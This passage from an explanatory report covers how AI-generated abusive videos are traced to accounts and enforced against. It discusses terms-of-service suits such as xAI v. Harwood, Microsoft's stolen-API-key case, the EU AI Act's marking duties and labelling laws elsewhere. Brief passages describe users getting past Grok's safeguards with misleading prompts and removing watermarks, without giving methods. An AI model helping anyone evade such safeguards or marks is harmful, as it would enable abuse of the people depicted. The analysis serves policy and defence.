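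In the teacher's case, the log entry for the video was accurate but pointed to the retired man whose password someone else had used.

A network address can reveal this, but only if it was recorded when the request was made. That address led to the household where the former pupil lived, while the one recorded at registration would have led the police to the retired man's house. NCMEC's phrase "registration or login IP address" covers both registration and later logins, so an investigator who receives a CyberTip should check which address it contains. Even a login address may be days older than the video if the user stayed signed in.

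The provider can also compare the suspicious session with the account's history. A new device, a login from an unfamiliar region and a sudden change in the kind of prompt would all suggest that the account was stolen, especially if the owner had recently asked to reset the password. None of these is conclusive, because people buy new phones and travel, and a guilty owner may claim that someone else used the account.

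False registration is a different problem because the account has no innocent pattern of use to compare with. The name, date of birth and email address may all be invented, and section 2258A allows a report to include identifying details that users supplied themselves. The police then have to rely on records the user did not simply type in, such as the payment, the device and the network address, though a stolen card or a relay service can make those misleading too. Agreement between records from separate companies helps most, for example if the internet company's customer also owns the phone number on the account and had access to the uploaded photograph.

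## Can terms of service be enforced against the people responsible?

A provider that has linked a harmful video to an account can close the account the same day under its terms of service, the contract it asks users to accept, without waiting for a prosecutor. Getting money from the person behind the account, or a court order against them, is much harder, and providers have rarely tried.

### Bans and their limits

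xAI's rules forbid sexualising or exploiting children, "undressing or nudifying real persons", pornographic depictions of people's likenesses, and uses that violate a person's privacy, according to the company's own complaint, quoted in Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok's CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026). Google's policy on generative AI and OpenAI's usage policies also ban the sexual exploitation of children and intimate imagery made without consent. Google's policy covers some false footage as well, because it forbids impersonating people in order to deceive, and passing off generated material as purely human work for the same purpose.

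Most of these rules apply to what the user makes, regardless of the prompt. Someone who gets an intimate deepfake with a plain request has broken xAI's rules, just like someone who used a jailbreak. The provider therefore doesn't have to prove that a user used a jailbreak before banning them.

The mildest response is to refuse the request, which leaves the user free to try again. The provider can also temporarily suspend the account, close it permanently, or report the user to NCMEC or the police. Closing an account carries little legal risk. In *Catching Up on X's TOS Formation Cases*, Goldman (2026) sees "no chance of success" for a man who sued the social network X without a lawyer over a closed account.

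But a banned user can register again with a new email address or run an open model at home. A provider can make it harder to return by refusing sign-ups that use the same payment card, phone number or device, although it then has to keep some data about everyone it has banned.

The threat of being cut off is stronger when the customer is another company. In the teacher's case, the provider's contract was with the photo-animation app, whose business would have stopped without the provider's service. The provider might have used that threat to get the user's details in days instead of weeks. A contract requiring the app to keep its records for longer than thirty days would have helped even more. Privacy law may limit what an app can hand over without a legal order, but a provider can at least insist that the app preserve the evidence.

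### 52,222 suspended accounts

xAI stated in its complaint of July 2026 that it had suspended 52,222 accounts and sent NCMEC 73,604 reports since the start of the year, and that these had led to at least 244 arrests. That is about one arrest for every 300 reports. The ratio probably understates what the reports will achieve, because investigations take months and many of the users may live outside the United States. On the other hand, an arrest is not a conviction, and the police may have had other evidence against some of the people they arrested.

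The totals leave out most of what an outsider would need to judge xAI's enforcement. They don't separate video from still images, or show how many people were behind the accounts, how many users had obtained abusive material before xAI suspended them, or how many suspensions it later reversed. Riverfront Times (2026) took all 52,222 suspensions to be for illegal content, but xAI's rules cover "illegal, harmful, or abusive" conduct, so some suspended users may have broken xAI's rules without breaking the law.

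The number of reports is also hard to interpret. It is close to the pace of 2025, when xAI sent over 135,000. If xAI counted the old reports it resubmitted by 10 January, the number of new ones was lower.

The number of suspended accounts also doesn't show how much material was made. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made roughly 3 million sexualised images in 11 days around the start of 2026, Tech Brew reports. Many of those images may not have broken the law, or even xAI's rules as the company applied them at the time, but the estimate is still far larger than the 52,222 suspensions in half a year. A fall in suspensions could mean either less abuse or less enforcement.

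### Microsoft sues people who were not its customers

A provider can sue people it hasn't identified. In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unnamed defendants in a federal court in Virginia over stolen access to its Azure OpenAI service. It alleged that they had taken API keys from paying customers, used them to reach the image generator DALL-E, and resold the access. The output included what Microsoft called "non-consensual intimate images of celebrities", according to Tech Brew. The case was mainly about images, but a thief could use stolen keys for a video service in the same way.

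A claim for breach of contract would have been weak because the intruders had never signed up as customers. Microsoft relied instead on statutes that apply to everyone, including the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act and the federal racketeering law.

The logs could show which keys the group had used, but those keys identified the victims of the theft. Microsoft identified members of the group after the court let it seize a website they depended on. The seizure interrupted the operation and produced evidence. After the court unsealed the filings in January 2025, members speculated in online chats about who the defendants were, and some wrote to Microsoft's lawyers to blame one another. In February, Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It said it had also identified two people in the United States, whom it did not name because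 of possible criminal investigations, and that it was preparing to refer the case to the police.

Whatever the final judgment, the practical gains were the website, the names and the evidence. An American court can order American companies to hand over a website, but damages would be harder to collect, because a judgment against someone in Iran or Vietnam is worth little unless a court there enforces it.

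A provider would struggle to use the computer fraud statute against an ordinary user. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who took a bribe to search a database had not violated the statute, because he had permission to use the database. A signed-in user who asks for a forbidden video is in a similar position. The former pupil in the teacher's case got in with another man's password, so under American law he would have more in common with Microsoft's defendants than with a customer who breaks the rules.

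### xAI v. Harwood

On 14 July 2026, xAI sued Terry Harwood, a 67-year-old from South Carolina, in a federal court in northern Texas. *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the case as apparently the first lawsuit by an AI company against one of its users over material that the company's system generated. Tech Brew found no evidence that Harwood had hacked Grok, and xAI treats him as an ordinary user who broke his contract.

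xAI alleges that Harwood opened multiple accounts and wrote "misleading prompts" to get past Grok's safeguards and make explicit deepfakes of both minors and adults, according to a CNN report carried by the broadcaster KRDO. He allegedly started from non-sexual photographs, Quartz (2026) reports. In the complaint, xAI calls this "a calculated scheme to weaponize Plaintiff's tool for criminal ends".

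xAI wants unspecified damages and a court order that permanently bars Harwood from Grok. Such an order would add something to an ordinary ban, because a user who comes back after a ban only breaks the terms again, while one who defies a court order can face a fine or jail for contempt. xAI also relies on an indemnity clause, in which the user promises to cover the company's losses. If Harwood's alleged victims sue xAI, the company wants him to pay what those suits cost it.

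The criminal case began earlier, with Harwood's arrest on 26 February. CyberTips had led investigators to him. The South Carolina Attorney General's *Four Upstate men arrested on Child Sexual Abuse Material charges* (2026) lists three counts of second-degree and five counts of third-degree sexual exploitation of a minor, each punishable by up to ten years in prison. Investigators accuse him of possessing and distributing the material. The announcement doesn't mention Grok. Harwood has not been convicted and is presumed innocent.

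No court appears to have ruled on xAI's claims by early December 2026. The criminal charges against Harwood could slow the civil case, because prosecutors might use anything he says in his defence, and judges sometimes pause civil suits for that reason. If he doesn't respond, xAI could win a default judgment without the court fully testing its argument that users are financially responsible for what Grok makes.

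### Who would pay?

xAI didn't have to find Harwood, since the police had already arrested him. A provider that starts with only an account would first have to go through the tracing described earlier, and it might end up with a teenager or someone in another country.

Enforcement also depends on whether the user can pay. Suppose a victim wins $1 million from a provider, and the user who made the material owns a house worth $150,000 and little else. Even a perfect indemnity clause would leave the provider to pay at least $850,000. The victim might also sue the user, and would then compete with the provider for the same house. A provider that cares about victims could promise to let them collect first.

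If Texas law governs the contract, xAI faces a further obstacle, because a general promise to cover "losses" might not extend to xAI's own negligence. Since 1987, Texas courts have enforced a promise to cover a company's own negligence only if the contract says so specifically, and since 1993 they have also required the clause to be conspicuous. A victim who sued xAI would probably accuse it of negligence in how it built or guarded Grok.

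For these reasons, a suit like this makes more sense as a deterrent than as a way to recover money, though its deterrent effect is doubtful too. Someone willing to risk ten years in prison on each count is unlikely to be put off by the prospect of owing xAI money. A civil suit might do more to deter people who make intimate deepfakes of adults in places where the police rarely act.

### Did the user accept the terms?

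A contract claim also fails if the user never agreed to the contract. A clickwrap requires the user to tick a box or press a button to accept the terms. A sign-in wrap is a line of text on the sign-up page which states that anyone who continues accepts the terms, and links to them. American courts routinely enforce clickwraps but look closely at sign-in wraps. In *Godun v. JustAnswer* (2025), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, found that a website's sign-in wraps had created no contract. Under its test, the notice must be reasonably conspicuous, and the user must do something that unambiguously shows agreement.

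Grok's sign-in wrap failed this test twice in 2026, though neither case involved harmful videos. In *Skaggs v. X.AI*, a user accused xAI of disclosing private information, and xAI tried to move the case to Texas under a clause in its terms. PPC Land's *xAI loses Texas venue bid as court finds Grok terms too faint* (2026) describes a sign-up screen with a black background and four buttons for different sign-up methods, followed by the line "Already have an account? Sign in". The notice about the terms was at the very bottom, below an empty space, in grey text with white links.

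Judge Beth Labson Freeman ruled on 13 August that the user had not agreed to xAI's terms. She reasoned that a new user picks one button and has no reason to read past a line meant for existing users to reach the notice at the bottom. The notice's white links also didn't stand out from the light grey text around them. xAI argued that the user had accepted the terms again each time he sent Grok a message, but the notice on the chat screen was also at the bottom, far from the box where he typed, and its links were not even underlined.

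xAI did win one point. Freeman accepted that someone who opens an optional account and uses it repeatedly should expect some terms to apply. The expectation was not enough without a visible notice.

In *Rose v. X.AI*, a customer complained about automatic renewals of his Grok subscription, and xAI tried to send the dispute to private arbitration. Judge Noël Wise refused xAI's request on 22 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Force Arbitration in SuperGrok Auto-Renewal Class Action* (2026), she adopted Freeman's reasoning about the same sign-up screen and noted that xAI had not required users to acknowledge the terms.

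X, the social network in the same corporate group, has its own terms and its own screens, and has done much better in court.

| Case | Service | How users learned of the terms | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Eliza Labs v. X*, California, October 2025 | X | The plaintiffs conceded that they had seen the terms | Moved to Texas |
| *Doe v. X*, California, November 2025 | X | Blue links between the buttons, a banner during a month's notice, press coverage | Moved to Texas |
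| *Skaggs v. X.AI*, California, August 2026 | Grok | Grey and white text at the bottom of the screen | Stayed in California |
| *Chen v. X*, New York, October 2026 | X | A blue underlined link near the button, then a pop-up | Moved to Texas |
| *Rose v. X.AI*, California, October 2026 | Grok | Grey and white text at the bottom of the screen | No arbitration |

In *Eliza Labs*, the judge found that the plaintiffs had not shown the "grave inconvenience" that would override a valid clause, according to MLex's *X wins transfer of US AI-agent antitrust litigation to Texas* (2025). In *Anthony Trupia v. X Corp. et al* (2026), the Northern District of California followed *Doe* and sent another case to Texas, but the plaintiff had not opposed the transfer. The plaintiff in *Chen* had no lawyer. Goldman doubts that this plaintiff's click on a pop-up button marked "Got it" should count as acceptance,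 since the pop-up had no notice that it would.

The decisions are easier to reconcile than the results suggest, because most of them depend on what a particular user could see on a particular screen. They matter for xAI's suit against Harwood because the breach and indemnity claims require a contract, and xAI probably also relies on its Texas clause to sue a South Carolina man in Texas. If Harwood signed up through the same screen, he could raise the same objection.

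He might still lose. A Texas judge doesn't have to follow the California rulings, and he allegedly opened several accounts, so he would have gone through the sign-up process several times. He also loses the right to object to the location if he doesn't do so early in the case.

Providers can avoid this problem with changes that Goldman (2026), in *Grok's TOS Formation Failed*, calls "trivially easy to implement". For enforcement against abusers, the most helpful changes would be a checkbox at sign-up for accepting the terms and a warning that quotes the relevant rule whenever the filters refuse a request. A user who dismisses such a warning and tries again can hardly claim not to have known the rule. The checkbox would not help against someone using a stolen account, because the account's owner ticked it.

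### When the terms bind the person in the picture

The same terms can also work against victims who have accounts. Ashley St. Clair, an influencer and the mother of one of Elon Musk's children, sued xAI in New York in January 2026 over explicit images that she says Grok made of her. xAI then sued her in Texas, arguing that she had broken its terms by suing in New York, according to Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On*. St. Clair called this "jurisdictional bullying", Law360's *X.AI LLC et al v. St Clair* (2026) reports. In June, the New York judge in her own suit enforced the clause requiring such suits to be filed in Texas. She had conceded in that case that she had seen the terms.

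Four other people brought a proposed class action in California, saying that Grok made sexualised images of them without their consent. xAI asked the judge to move the case to Texas, arguing that three of them, who use X, had each clicked "Got it" twice on notices of new terms. The plaintiffs' lawyers replied that xAI had not produced a screenshot of either sign-up screen, and that one account dated from 2009, when the terms did not bind users to later changes. KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* (2026) sets out both arguments. On 28 September, the judge declined to pause or move the case, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*.

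A contract clause that sends victims to a distant court doesn't help trace or punish the person who made the images. The teacher in the invented case would have faced this problem only if she also used the service. A provider could exempt people who complain about images of themselves from the clause and still keep it for suits against users like Harwood.

### Does suing users shift the blame?

Critics see the Harwood suit as an attempt to hold one user responsible for a weakness in the product. Mike Masnick of Techdirt calls it "quite a move" to sue a user for something the company had enabled its tool to do. He points out that Musk had joined the trend of using Grok to put people in bikinis, and replied "perfect" when it made such a picture of him. Riverfront Times objects that xAI picked a man who was already under arrest, and that suing one person can't solve a problem that involves tens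 of thousands of accounts.

xAI answers that Grok is a "neutral tool, subject to user control". Its complaint opens with a post in which Musk promised that people who make illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as people who upload it. There is something to this. A person who deliberately makes sexual images of a child is responsible for doing so, even if the safeguards were poor, and xAI's failings would not excuse him.

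The comparison with uploading is weaker when applied to xAI's own role. Someone who uploads an illegal picture already has it, whereas Grok produces a new one. Parts of xAI's argument also conflict. To show that Harwood's prompts were misleading, xAI has to describe safeguards that should have refused them, but a tool that refuses some requests is not neutral in the way that a camera is. A ruling on what Harwood owes xAI also cannot settle what xAI owes the victims, because they are not parties to the suit.

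xAI's own logs should show how much trickery Harwood needed, but they could hurt the company as well as help it. A long run of refusals followed by a cleverly worded request would support its story. It would also raise the question of why xAI had not suspended the account after the first few refusals. The alleged multiple accounts are awkward for the same reason. If xAI had banned one of them earlier, the ban didn't work, and if it hadn't, he may have opened the others without anyone at the company noticing.

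## What does the EU AI Act require a video service to mark?

Most of the marks described so far began as voluntary company policies, such as OpenAI's use of Content Credentials on Sora videos and Google's use of SynthID. Article 50 of the AI Act now makes marking a legal duty in the European Union, including for foreign companies that offer their services there.

Article 50(2) requires providers to ensure that their systems' output is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". Article 50(4) requires deployers to disclose that a deepfake is artificial. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how to apply both paragraphs. The guidelines aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

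### Which videos and which companies?

A provider must mark each video and give people a way to detect the mark, so a watermark that only the provider's staff can read isn't enough. If the video has sound, the provider must mark the soundtrack as well as the picture.

A service doesn't have to mark a video for standard edits such as rescaling, correcting the colours or blurring a face. It must mark a video if AI replaced a face, inserted a person, changed the shape of a body or created realistic footage of an event that never happened.

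Live output may also be exempt if nobody records it or passes it on, marking it isn't technically feasible, and the people watching know that AI is involved. A face swap on a video call would not qualify if the person at the other end believed the face was real.

The duty falls on the company that offers the system under its own name. In the teacher's case, that would be the company behind the photo-animation app. It could rely on a watermark from the provider whose model it rents, but it would still be responsible if the watermark was missing or inadequate.

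The model provider's own duty is less clear in such a case. Article 50 covers AI systems and does not explicitly apply to general-purpose models, although the European Commission encourages model providers to add marks. This could matter for services like Sora's developer version, which left its output unmarked. A company in that position could now argue that the app's developer has to mark the video. A regulator might reply that a finished video generator is a system, however customers access it.

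Open-source systems have no general exemption from Article 50. But someone who publishes only a model, not a complete working system, doesn't have to mark anything. A person who runs that model at home may therefore produce unmarked video without any provider having broken the rule.

### The four tests

A provider's marks and detectors must be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable. They are effective if they let people distinguish the system's output from other content. They are reliable if they are accurate on unaltered files, across the full range of videos the system can make. They are robust if they stay accurate after someone changes the file, whether through ordinary handling such as compression or through a deliberate attack. They are interoperable if they work across different companies' systems, so that people can detect AI video regardless of which technique marked it.

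A watermark can do well on one test and badly on another. Video Seal's watermark, for example, is reliable on undamaged videos but not robust to heavy H.265 compression. The European Commission assesses a provider's techniques together, so metadata can make up for some of a watermark's weaknesses and vice versa.

Providers have to meet the tests only "as far as this is technically feasible", taking into account the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. The Commission interprets feasibility objectively, so it doesn't depend on one company's resources. A start-up, for example, can't excuse a missing watermark by saying it has few engineers. But a provider doesn't have to use a technique that nobody has developed or put on the market, and the state of the art doesn't include experimental research.

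Cost can justify weaker marking in a few cases, such as a car navigation system whose output stays inside the product. A public video service would find it hard to justify weaker marking on similar grounds.

Because of the feasibility limit, the lack of a readable mark on a video doesn't prove that its provider broke the law. If even the best available watermark fails against attackers who fully understand it, a determined attacker can remove the mark even when the provider has complied with Article 50. The provider must still update its techniques as better ones mature.

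### When the duties began

All of Article 50 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law gave providers of existing systems four more months to start marking. *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* (Ball, 2026) identifies that law as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 June 2026 | The Commission publishes a voluntary code of practice |
| 20 July 2026 | The Commission publishes its guidelines |
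| 2 August 2026 | Deployers must disclose deepfakes, and systems new to the EU market must mark their output |
| 2 December 2026 | Systems that were on the EU market before 2 August must mark their output too |
| 2 February 2027 | Companies that signed the code must have a way for their watermark detectors to work with others |

A video that an established service generated in October 2026 may therefore lawfully lack a mark. Providers also don't have to mark anything they generated before 2 August, which includes every video from the Sora app. A separate ban on AI systems that make intimate deepfakes or CSAM also took effect on 2 December, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026).

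### Two marks on every video

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) sets out specific measures for complying with Article 50. Independent experts drafted it, and signing is voluntary. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have judged it adequate. A company can therefore use it to demonstrate compliance, although signing is not conclusive proof.

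No single technique currently passes all four tests for video, so signatories must use two: digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark. The metadata must include a timestamp and record whether AI generated or manipulated the content. The Code does not name a standard, but IPTC (2026) interprets the Code's provisions on richer provenance metadata as referring to C2PA. A signatory may later switch to a single technique if it can prove to regulators that the technique works at least as well.

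The compulsory metadata doesn't include the name of the service. The Code only encourages signatories to add the names of the system and its provider, the time of generation and, for edited videos, the type of change. The omission may not matter much with C2PA, because the signing certificate already identifies the product.

The watermark is more likely to reach an investigator. Under the Code, signatories' marks and detectors should, as far as feasible, cope with recompression, cropping, mirroring, rotation, screen recording and filming a screen with a camera. Published tests of video watermarks mostly omit the last two. Signatories must also assess how well their marks resist removal and copying, including whether the detector can recognise a mark that someone has tampered with to misrepresent a video's origin.

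But the Code has no pass mark for any of these tests. Signatories have to demonstrate "low error rates", which could mean a false-positive rate of 0.1%, as in Google's image test, or 3 in 10 million, as in the 48-bit example. Until recognised benchmarks exist, each company can use its own. Companies must give regulators their compliance documents on request but don't have to publish their results. In its comments on the second draft, WITNESS (2026) named public reporting as one of four areas that needed strengthening, along with privacy, the integrity of the provenance chain and the rules for open-weight models.

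### Free detectors, and a way to find the right one

Signatories must let people check content free of charge. A company with fewer than a million monthly users may charge a reasonable fee for very large numbers of requests if its detector is expensive to run. Every signatory must give police, regulators, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and civil society groups unlimited free checks. Google is a signatory, so it needs to lift the limits on its public website for these groups or offer them another way to check content.

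A person who checks a file can ask for a digitally signed copy of the result, containing at least a hash of the file, the detector's identity and the time. This would help someone like the teacher's lawyer, because a credential that validates today may fail later. The result must also show, where feasible, whether the detector found metadata or a watermark. Signatories must delete the uploaded content immediately after the check, but may briefly keep minimal data such as traffic logs for security.

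Ball objects that providers can formally satisfy Article 50(2) with detectors that most people can't access. Google opened its detector to the public two days after she wrote this, but part of her criticism still applies, because someone who receives a marked picture in a group chat learns nothing from the mark unless they check it. The European Commission accepts this. Providers must inform people by the time of "first exposure", and the Commission interprets this, for machine-readable marks, as the moment when a person opens the detector to check the content.

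Even a person who wants to check a video may not know which company's detector to use. By 2 February 2027, signatories must adopt at least one way around this problem:

- a standard connection through which one tool can send the video to the relevant companies' detectors
- a publicly readable "signpost" in the video that indicates which detector to use
- a shared detector that any other signatory can join
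- another method that works comparably well

A signpost would be the most useful for tracing, because it could lead an investigator straight to the right company even when the metadata is gone. Google's SynthID website is already close to a shared detector, but it doesn't identify the company whose system made the video, and the Code doesn't clearly require a shared detector to do so. With a detector that doesn't identify the company, an investigator might learn sooner that a video is synthetic but still have to write to every member of the group.

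The Code also covers services that close. A company that withdraws its own detector without replacing it has to make the detector available to regulators so that they can still check old videos. Other investigators would presumably need to ask the regulators for help.

### What the Code says about removing marks

Signatories' terms of use or documentation must forbid tampering with metadata marks or intentionally removing them. For open-source systems, a note recommending this is enough. Signatories also may not sell or promote tools whose purpose is to defeat machine-readable marks.

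These rules wouldn't have stopped the websites that offered to erase Sora's visible watermark. The sites had not signed anything, and the Code's ban on removal tools covers only machine-readable marks. The contractual ban is also hard to enforce against someone outside the contract. A parent who screen-records a deepfake removes the metadata, probably without intending to, and may never have accepted the generator's terms.

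Another measure should help trace videos that pass through several services. When a user uploads content that already has metadata marks, a signatory must keep the marks it can recognise, where technically feasible. Suppose someone generates a still picture with one company's tool and animates it with another's. If both companies follow the Code and nobody removes the marks, the video could contain evidence of both steps, giving the police two accounts to ask about.

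Social platforms have no such duty under Article 50 when they only pass on other people's content. The European Commission "strongly" encourages them to preserve marks and labels, but the eight platforms that dropped the credentials from The Washington Post's clip would not break Article 50 by doing the same today. A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires the largest platforms to reduce systemic risks such as disinformation, and it lists prominent labels on deepfakes as one measure.

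### Who has signed?

The European Commission's list of 18 November 2026 has 103 signatories for the part on providers and 219 for the part on deployers. Some organisations signed both, so there are 266 in total. Google, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Synthesia are among the provider signatories that matter for video.

The figure of 103 doesn't show how much of the video market the Code covers, because many signatories have little to do with video generation. Lufthansa and the Barcelona Provincial Council are both on the provider list. Several prominent video companies are missing:

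- xAI
- Runway, Luma and Pika, which specialise in video generation
- Kuaishou, ByteDance and MiniMax, three Chinese companies with video generators
- Midjourney and Adobe, which are better known for images

A company that hasn't signed the Code may still mark its videos. ByteDance has a public detector that accepts video, and Adobe leads the Content Authenticity Initiative. Companies that haven't signed must still obey Article 50, but they have to show by other means that their measures are adequate. The European Commission suggests that they compare their measures with the Code and explain any gaps, and it warns that they may face more requests for information. Regulators can treat a company's work under the Code as a reason to reduce a fine.

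Because xAI did not sign the Code, it has more to explain. It also does not have to meet the Code's February deadline, although interoperability is one of the four tests in Article 50 itself. An investigator with a suspected Grok video may therefore have to wait longer for a detector that works with the others.

### A mark without a name

The marking duty concerns how content was made, not "who created the content", in the European Commission's words. A provider that puts the same watermark in every video can comply fully, even if it cannot trace any of the videos to an account.

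The guidelines also discourage the account codes described earlier. They say providers should not process information about the creator for marking and detection, and should delete other personal data as soon as it is no longer needed for detection. This probably doesn't rule out account codes altogether, because a provider could argue that it needs a separate, private code to investigate abuse. It would have to justify that code under data protection law rather than Article 50.

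Signed metadata raises the same concern. WITNESS complained that the second draft of the Code acknowledged privacy elsewhere but not in its measure on metadata, and that companies would disagree about what counts as personal data in metadata. The final version tells signatories to leave privacy-sensitive information out of the richer metadata unless it is strictly necessary or the user asks for it, and encourages them to store any such information separately. Under that approach, the software in WITNESS's scenario would not have put the filmmaker's name in the exported file by default.

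Fingerprints and logs could fill the gap for tracing, but under the European Commission's Code both are optional and neither can replace the two marks. A signatory that uses them for detection must record only the output. It must also let users control what it logs and how long it keeps the data, and delete logs containing output once they have served their purpose. Taken literally, the requirement for user control could let the maker of an intimate deepfake limit the record that would lead back to them.

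A provider can reduce that risk by keeping a separate security log with its own legal basis and retention period. The Code doesn't forbid this, but it states that its logging measure creates no general commitment to retain prompts. Article 50 would not have required the app in the teacher's case to keep the prompt for more than thirty days.

### Labels, and the people who don't have to use them

The AI Act defines a deepfake as AI-generated or manipulated images, sound or video that resemble existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The definition isn't limited to sexual material and doesn't require any intention to deceive. The European Commission also includes things that could plausibly exist, so realistic footage of an explosion at an invented railway station would count, but a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower would not.

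Deployers have to label such videos so that viewers can recognise them without a special tool, and can't rely on the provider's hidden marks for this. Under the Code, the label is an icon with the letters "AI", for example in the top right corner. It must appear at the start and, where possible, at regular intervals, so that some clips and screenshots also show it. Works that are evidently artistic or satirical can use a less intrusive label.

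But private users such as the former pupil in the teacher's case are not deployers, so they have no such duty. The Commission's examples of exempt use include making deepfakes in a personal capacity and spreading them on social media. The provider would still have to mark the video.

The exemption doesn't cover professional activity. Someone who regularly earns money from intimate deepfakes would have to label them, and so would an advertising agency that makes false footage for a client. The rule can also apply to a deployer outside the EU who posts a deepfake on the open internet and foresees that people in the EU will see it. Labelling an illegal video doesn't make it legal. An abuser who ignores the criminal law is also unlikely to add a label, and the label doesn't have to include the maker's name.

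### Fines and enforcement

A company that breaks Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. A provider with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €300 million, and a small app company with a turnover of €20 million up to €600,000.

National market surveillance authorities enforce most of the rules. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, supervises systems that a company has built on its own general-purpose model. It would supervise Google's own video service if Veo counts as such a model, whereas a national authority would normally supervise another company's app that pays to use Veo. The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees the EU's own institutions and can fine them up to €750,000.

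Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to a market surveillance authority. If the teacher lived in the EU and the app had left her video unmarked, she could complain without knowing who made it. The authority could investigate and fine the company, but Article 50 gives her no right to the user's name.

Enforcement is at an early stage, and the transition period covered many services for most of the autumn. Companies that appeared to have no public detector when Indicator and WITNESS looked in August had until December to provide one for their older systems. Since 2 December, regulators have been able to require both marks and detectors from those companies too.

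## What do other countries require to be marked, recorded or removed?

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires a mark showing that a video is synthetic, but the mark doesn't have to name the service, and nobody has to keep the corresponding log entry. Some laws elsewhere require the service's name, a record or both. Others require platforms to remove harmful copies, whether or not anyone has traced them.

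California's AI Transparency Act took effect on 2 August 2026, and a second law, SB 1000, rewrote much of it on 30 September. China's labelling measures have applied since 1 September 2025. South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, and India's rules on synthetic media followed in February.

### What the mark must contain

California relies on a hidden mark, which the act calls a latent disclosure. In the current text, which CalMatters (2026) reproduces, the disclosure must convey:

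- the provider's name
- the name and version of the generator
- the time and date when the generator created or altered the content
- a unique identifier
- whether the generator created or altered the content

These details wouldn't fit in a 96-bit watermark, but the act allows the disclosure to link to a permanent website that contains them, so a watermark with only a reference number could be enough. Metadata alone probably isn't enough, because the disclosure must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", as far as technically feasible, and a screen recording drops metadata.

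In the teacher's case, such a mark would have given the provider's staff the date of the request and a number to look up, so they wouldn't have needed a fingerprint search. But the act doesn't specify what the identifier has to identify or require the provider to record it in a service log.

Providers must also offer a free tool that checks whether their own generator made or altered a video. People must be able to upload a file or submit a link, and to use the tool without visiting the provider's website. The tool shows the provenance data it finds, but it can show personal information only if the person concerned has expressly agreed. It might therefore leave out an identifier that leads to an account, so an investigator would have to ask the provider to read it.

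The act forbids providers from requiring more personal information from the tool's users than is strictly necessary. Google's SynthID website makes people sign in, so Google may have to justify the sign-in or offer Californians another way to check a file. The act does allow reasonable limits on access to prevent misuse.

SB 1000 dropped an earlier duty to offer users a visible label. *California AI Transparency Act* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, argues that visible labels imply that all unlabeled content is authentic.

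China requires both kinds of label, which Inside Privacy's *China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI-Generated Content* (2025) calls explicit and implicit. The service that generates a realistic video must put a visible label on the opening frame and near the playback area. Under the national standard translated in Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*, the letters must be at least 5% as high as the picture's shortest side and stay on screen for at least two seconds. On a phone video 1,080 pixels wide, the minimum height is 54 pixels.

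China's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content*, available in English from AGORA, require a hidden label in the file's metadata. The label indicates that the content is synthetic and gives the service's name or code and a number for the content. The rules encourage invisible watermarks but don't require them, so a screen recording may preserve the visible label but lose the name and number that an investigator needs.

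India also requires a prominent label and, where technically feasible, permanent metadata or another provenance mechanism with a unique identifier. According to Bar and Bench's *Centre amends IT Rules to regulate AI-generated content*, the identifier is meant to show "the computer resource used to generate or modify" the content. It therefore leads to a service, not to one of its users. Routine editing, such as formatting or transcription, is exempt if it doesn't produce a false or misleading record.

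South Korea's AI Basic Act requires companies that offer generative AI to label its output. If a video is hard to tell from reality, the company must disclose that it is AI-generated in a way people can clearly recognise, although the notice can be less intrusive for artistic works. The label doesn't have to name the service, and private users don't have to label their videos.

### Companies that rent the model, and sites that host it

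An app that rents a model could break the trail by leaving out the mark. Under California's act, a provider that licenses its generator must tell the licensee about its legal duties. If the provider learns that an identifiable licensee has modified the generator so that it no longer complies, the provider must end the licence or send a notice within 72 hours. The licensee then has 96 hours to fix the generator or stop using it, and to report back. If the licensee does neither or sends no report, the provider must inform the state's Attorney General.

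The two periods add up to seven days, during which the licensee could go on producing unmarked videos. The earlier version of the act required the provider to revoke the licence, so SB 1000 gives licensees a second chance. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), the act also states that providers don't have to monitor their licensees. A provider that never looks at its customers' output may never learn of a violation, so the 72 hours may never start. It could test a few videos from each large customer with little effort, but the act leaves that decision to the provider.

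It is also unclear whether the rule covers an app that loses the mark only when it converts the finished file, because the app's company might say that it hasn't modified the generator. SB 1000 removed the threshold of one million monthly users, so a small company that produces its own public video generator now has to mark its output, as a large one does. It can send people to another company's checking tool if that tool reads its marks.

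A 2025 amendment, the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025), also covers websites that offer model weights or source code for download. From 1 January 2027, these sites may not knowingly offer a generator that doesn't add the required disclosures. This goes further than the EU's rules, which exempt someone who publishes only a model. California's rule should make unmarked generators harder to find on mainstream sites, but it won't affect the copies people already have.

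### Who has to keep a record?

California's act has no rule on keeping service logs, so a provider could embed a unique identifier in a video and delete the matching log entry a week later. The federal duty to preserve reported CSAM doesn't cover an intimate deepfake of an adult.

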